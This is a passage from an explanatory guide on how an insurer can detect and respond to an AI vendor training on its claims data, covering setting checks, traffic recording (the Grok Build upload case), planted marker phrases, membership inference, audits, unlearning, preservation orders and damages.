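| Plant marker text and look for it later | The text probably came from the insurer, through training or by another route | Almost nothing |
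| Demand records of training datasets | The provider admits the use | The provider denies it, and the denial is as reliable as its records |
| Audit | Particular records went into a particular model | The auditor found no use in the systems and period examined |

### Settings, and the ChatGPT switch

An administrator can check in a few minutes which plan each account is on and whether training and the rating button are off. A mistake can last until the next check. At 12,000 drafts a day, a setting that changes just after a monthly check exposes about 220,000 drafts before the next one. Checking weekly reduces that to 60,000.

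Each check should end with a dated screenshot. Screenshots would have been useful evidence in September 2026, when some ChatGPT users on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, reported that they had turned off "Improve the model for everyone" and later found it on again. According to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), one had turned it off only the week before, and another found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Several other users, notably in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years.

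An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes great care over privacy, but did not explain the reports. That week OpenAI called a different complaint "flatly false". A developer had suggested that a user who opted out in the app might also have to opt out in the privacy portal, and OpenAI answered that either opt-out is enough.

The reports are weak evidence. The AI Downside is an anonymous blog, and the users mostly relied on memory. Some may have looked at a second account, or at a browser where they weren't signed in. No user showed that OpenAI had trained on a chat after an opt-out. But an app can easily lose a setting during an update or a change of plan, so it makes sense to check the setting after either one.

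### Network traffic, and Grok Build

The insurer's IT staff can route a handler's traffic through a proxy, a program that copies everything passing between the computer and the internet. Encryption usually doesn't prevent this, because the staff control the computer and can make it trust the proxy.

In July 2026, the independent researcher cereblab used this method on Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes planting a file with a unique marker in a code repository and telling the tool to reply "OK" without reading any files. The tool uploaded the whole repository anyway, including its history. cereblab rebuilt the repository from the recorded upload and found the marker in it. The same test on a second repository gave the same result. Turning off "Improve the model" did not stop the upload, because that setting only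 controls training.

SpaceXAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*. The company stopped the uploads on 13 July by changing a setting on its own servers. According to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site unrelated to the forum, the company said on X that it never stores code from business teams with zero data retention. It told other users to run a "/privacy" command, which turns off retention and deletes data already uploaded. But cereblab tested the command and found that it doesn't limit what the tool sends. Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded so far, though Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion.

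The evidence for the uploads is strong. cereblab published its method and digital fingerprints of the recorded files, and SpaceXAI's response is consistent with the finding. Whether SpaceXAI trained on the code is unknown, and cereblab doesn't claim that it did.

Negative results from this kind of test are less reliable. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) reports that nine runs of a similar test on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini tool found no markers and no uploaded repositories. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run site, and the test used one prompt on one computer with default settings. A provider can also change what its software sends without an update, as SpaceXAI did. Tests can also miss uploads. cereblab's measurement missed a separate process that was uploading Grok Build's data, so cereblab at first concluded that the uploads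 were failing.

The insurer could learn from a recording that the drafting tool sends every keystroke, or that it sends claim files to an analytics company the contract doesn't mention. But a recording can't show what the vendor does with the files afterwards.

### Marker text and membership tests

The insurer can learn about training from outside only by looking at what the model writes. It could create 50 fictional leak claims and have handlers correct the drafts as usual, each time adding an odd but harmless phrase, such as a request for a plumber's "signed and unhurried" report. No real policyholder would receive these letters. The phrase should use ordinary words, because a vendor's filters may remove codes and names.

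The insurer should first write 1,000 equally odd phrases, choose one at random and leave the dated list with its lawyer. If a model has never seen any of the phrases, the chosen one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first when all 1,000 are later ranked by how likely the model is to write them. Coincidence is even less plausible if the tool writes the phrase unprompted in another company's letter.

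But the phrase could also have reached rivals without training. The vendor may have mixed up customers' files in the store of old letters that the tool consults, or an engineer may have copied the phrase into the tool's standing instructions. A handler may also have taken it to a new job. To test for this, the insurer can put a second phrase in its internal manual and never enter it in the tool. If rivals start using both phrases, a former employee becomes a more likely source.

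If the phrase never appears, the insurer has learned very little. One hundred customers with this insurer's volume would produce 52.8 million corrections a year, and 50 of those may not noticeably affect the model even if the vendor trained on all 50.

Membership inference tests check whether a model was trained on a text, without planting anything beforehand. Models often predict a text better if they were trained on it. The tester compares how well the model predicts the text with how well other models do, some trained on the text and some not. The tester usually needs the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which drafting tools rarely show.

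The signal from a single record is often too weak to show whether a model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal weakens as models and datasets grow, so newer tests combine many records. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that scores for texts in the training data overlap with scores for texts outside it.

Claims letters pose a further problem because they resemble one another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, trained 128 copies of a small language model on news articles, many of which exist in several slightly different versions. They set the test to wrongly flag 1% of articles as training data when the data contained neither the article nor a near-copy. When the data contained a near-copy but not the article itself, the test wrongly flagged the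 article 99.7% of the time. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining did not solve the problem.

The value of a positive result depends on the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(positive | text was in training) / P(positive | text was not in training)

Without near-copies, the ratio was about 62. If the insurer initially put the chance that the vendor had trained on a letter at 50%, a positive result would raise it to 62/63, or about 98%. But a hundred insurers that use the same drafting tool produce near-copies of one another's letters every day. With near-copies, the ratio was about 1, so a positive result would leave the probability at 50%.

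The test did reliably detect that a model had seen some version of an article. This could help an insurer whose letters are unlike anyone else's. A random marker phrase is better evidence for most insurers, because no near-copy of it should exist elsewhere.

### Training records and audits

The insurer can also ask the vendor directly, but it needs to word the question carefully. Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had spent months working on a problem in ChatGPT when OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its Astra model had solved a related one. Thom asked OpenAI whether his chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while working on the proof. Notebookcheck's *"Plainly dishonest"* (2026) reports that a researcher replied in one line that this had not happened.

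Weeks later, OpenAI published results on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Two other mathematicians had been working on the same subject, and one of them, Buckmaster, says they put their drafts into Codex. OpenAI said it had accessed no specific user data. But it also said it "cannot rule out" the unlikely possibility that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Thom now believes the earlier answer covered only direct access. Thom had left the training setting on until 29 June, so OpenAI may have been entitled to use the older chats.

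These cases show that once a provider removes users' IDs, it may no longer be able to tell whose data it used, though neither shows that a proof depended on anyone's chats. The contract should therefore require the vendor to list the customers whose records go into each training run before it removes their names. The insurer should also read every document the vendor publishes about its models, since a disclosure like SpaceXAI's about the Cursor data may appear in only one of them.

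An auditor with access to the vendor's systems can check its answers by tracing a random sample of corrections. If the vendor trained on a fraction f of them, a sample of n will include at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1%, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If f is one in 10,000, the chance is 3%. These figures assume that the auditor can see all the relevant systems and trace each correction through them. General security certificates rarely cover training, so the insurer needs audit rights that do. An audit is expensive, so it makes most sense after a cheaper check has raised suspicion.

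### Removing data from a trained model

If the vendor deletes the insurer's corrections from its logs, it can't train on them again and a hacker can't steal them, but the models it has already trained don't change. Deletion also destroys evidence, so the insurer should first ask the vendor to preserve the records and block their use.

The most reliable remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before the insurer's data went in, and train it again without that data. The number of calculations is roughly

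C = 6 · P · T

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. Suppose the vendor adapted a model with 30 billion parameters using a year's corrections from 100 insurers, at 3,800 tokens each. T is then about 200 billion and C about 3.6 × 10²². A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need 25,000 hours, which costs $75,000 at $3 an hour. A model developer that had mixed the data into a large general model from the start might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

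Retraining is harder for a provider that learns from live use, as Cursor does, because it can't rerun the updates with one customer's data left out. It would have to go back to an earlier version of the model and collect new responses. A private copy of the model is much simpler to deal with, since the provider can delete it.

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining from an earlier version. The provider typically adjusts the model to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while trying to keep its other answers the same. The provider can then show that the model no longer produces the text in tests. That is useful, but some of the information may remain in the weights.

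Providers often compress a model by rounding its weights to save memory. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that this can cancel the effect of unlearning. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the compressed model keeps one decimal place, both values become 0.5. If this happens to enough weights, the model can recover part of what it had supposedly forgotten. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) proposes an unlearning method that held up substantially better after compression on a standard set of tests, with similar performance on other tasks. The insurer should ask the vendor to test the compressed version that customers use.

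Even a good method may remove the letters but leave the plumber rule. After the shared model began applying the rule, other insurers' handlers may have accepted drafts that contained it, and the vendor may have trained on those drafts too.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also stop a provider from deleting records. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted users' chats as evidence. On 13 May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order included temporary chats and API outputs that OpenAI normally kept for 30 days. OpenAI could therefore still have a copy of a chat about an illness after the user had deleted it.

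VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI held the other chats in separate storage that only a small legal and security team could open.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and the judge formally lifted it on 9 October. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI still had to keep its previously saved logs available for the case and preserve data from accounts the Times had flagged. Later in October, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the newspaper was still demanding that the company keep a set of data from April to September.

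The Times also asked for a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI proposed targeted searches of the sample instead, but the newspaper refused. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order to hand over the sample, according to a reposted newsletter, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*. A customer with very sensitive data is safer with zero retention than with a promise to delete, because a court can't make the provider preserve a copy it never kept.

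### Damages, deletion orders and class actions

Contract damages are meant to put the insurer in the position it would have been in if the vendor had kept its promise. The insurer valued its edge at $5 million, but a court would want proof that rivals had caught up because of the tool and that this cost the insurer money. The contract may also cap damages at one year's fees, which are $1.2 million.

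A claim for what permission would have cost may be easier to prove. The vendor's offer of a $180,000 discount is good evidence of that price, though courts don't always accept this measure for a breach of contract. The parties can avoid a dispute over the measure by including a clause that sets a sum for each breach. Courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate and not a punishment.

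US trade secret law offers more options. A court can award the insurer its loss plus any further gain the vendor made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the vendor acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. It can also forbid further use of the secret. The insurer would still have to show that the loss or gain it claims came from misuse of the secret. In 2022 a Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian more than $2 billion against its rival Pegasystems. An appeals court overturned the award in 2024, partly because the trial judge had required Pegasystems to prove which of its sales were unrelated to the secrets.

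Regulators can sometimes get a model deleted, which is difficult in a private lawsuit. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos from closed accounts. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar condition in 2022 over children's data.

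Those models were small and specialized, and a regulator would probably hesitate to order the deletion of a general model that millions of people use. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that OpenAI's initial collection of personal information from websites and licensed datasets was overbroad, but a finding like that doesn't remove anything from a model.

Individual users rarely lose enough to sue alone, so they bring class actions, which depend on evidence they usually don't have. In January 2025 a LinkedIn subscriber sued the company, alleging that it had shared private messages to train AI. The subscriber dropped the case nine days later, after LinkedIn provided evidence that it had not done so.

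Class actions are more powerful when a law sets an amount per violation, as in the wiretap suits against notetaking services. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, for downloading pirated books. US copyright law lets owners of registered works claim fixed sums without proving a loss, an option that few chat users or insurers have.

In the EU, people must show harm to get compensation, but the harm can be slight. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data is enough, and suggested about €100 for a person whose Facebook data had leaked. If courts applied that figure to 100,000 policyholders whose files had been used for training, the total would be €10 million, and the insurer could owe part of it for failing to supervise its vendor.

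### When the marker appears in a rival's letter

Suppose a policyholder sends the insurer a letter that a neighbour received from a rival, which uses the same drafting tool. It asks for a "signed and unhurried" plumber's report. The insurer's first steps should be these:

1. **Save the evidence.** Keep the letter, a note of how it arrived, the dated list of phrases and the logs of the fictional claims. Suspend any routine deletion that would affect them, and put a lawyer in charge.
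2. **Look for other routes.** Search sent letters and internal documents for the phrase, check whether any handlers have moved to the rival, and find out whether the second phrase has appeared too.
3. **Repeat the result.** If the vendor's terms allow it, open a new trial account with no access to the insurer's files and draft 20 leak letters. If the phrase appears there, the shared model, the standing instructions or a shared store of letters is a likely source.
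4. **Limit further exposure.** Turn off the rating button and keep the most sensitive claims out of the tool. Don't cancel the contract yet, because cancellation may start the countdown to the deletion of the logs.
5. **Write to the vendor.** Demand that it preserve its logs, training records and saved versions of the model. Ask which models, reward models, test sets and instructions have used the insurer's records, including de-identified ones, and which suppliers received them. Don't quote the phrase, since the vendor could then filter it out.
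6. **Check the reporting deadlines.** The fictional claims contain nobody's personal data, but real claim files may have taken the same route. Under the GDPR, the insurer must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

If an engineer copied the phrase into the standing instructions, the vendor can remove it the same day. If the shared model learned it, the insurer can ask the vendor to retrain from an earlier version and pay for its past use of the corrections. On the figures above, retraining would cost the vendor about $75,000, and a year's permission would cost $180,000. A lawsuit could easily cost both sides more than that, so the vendor has good reason to settle.
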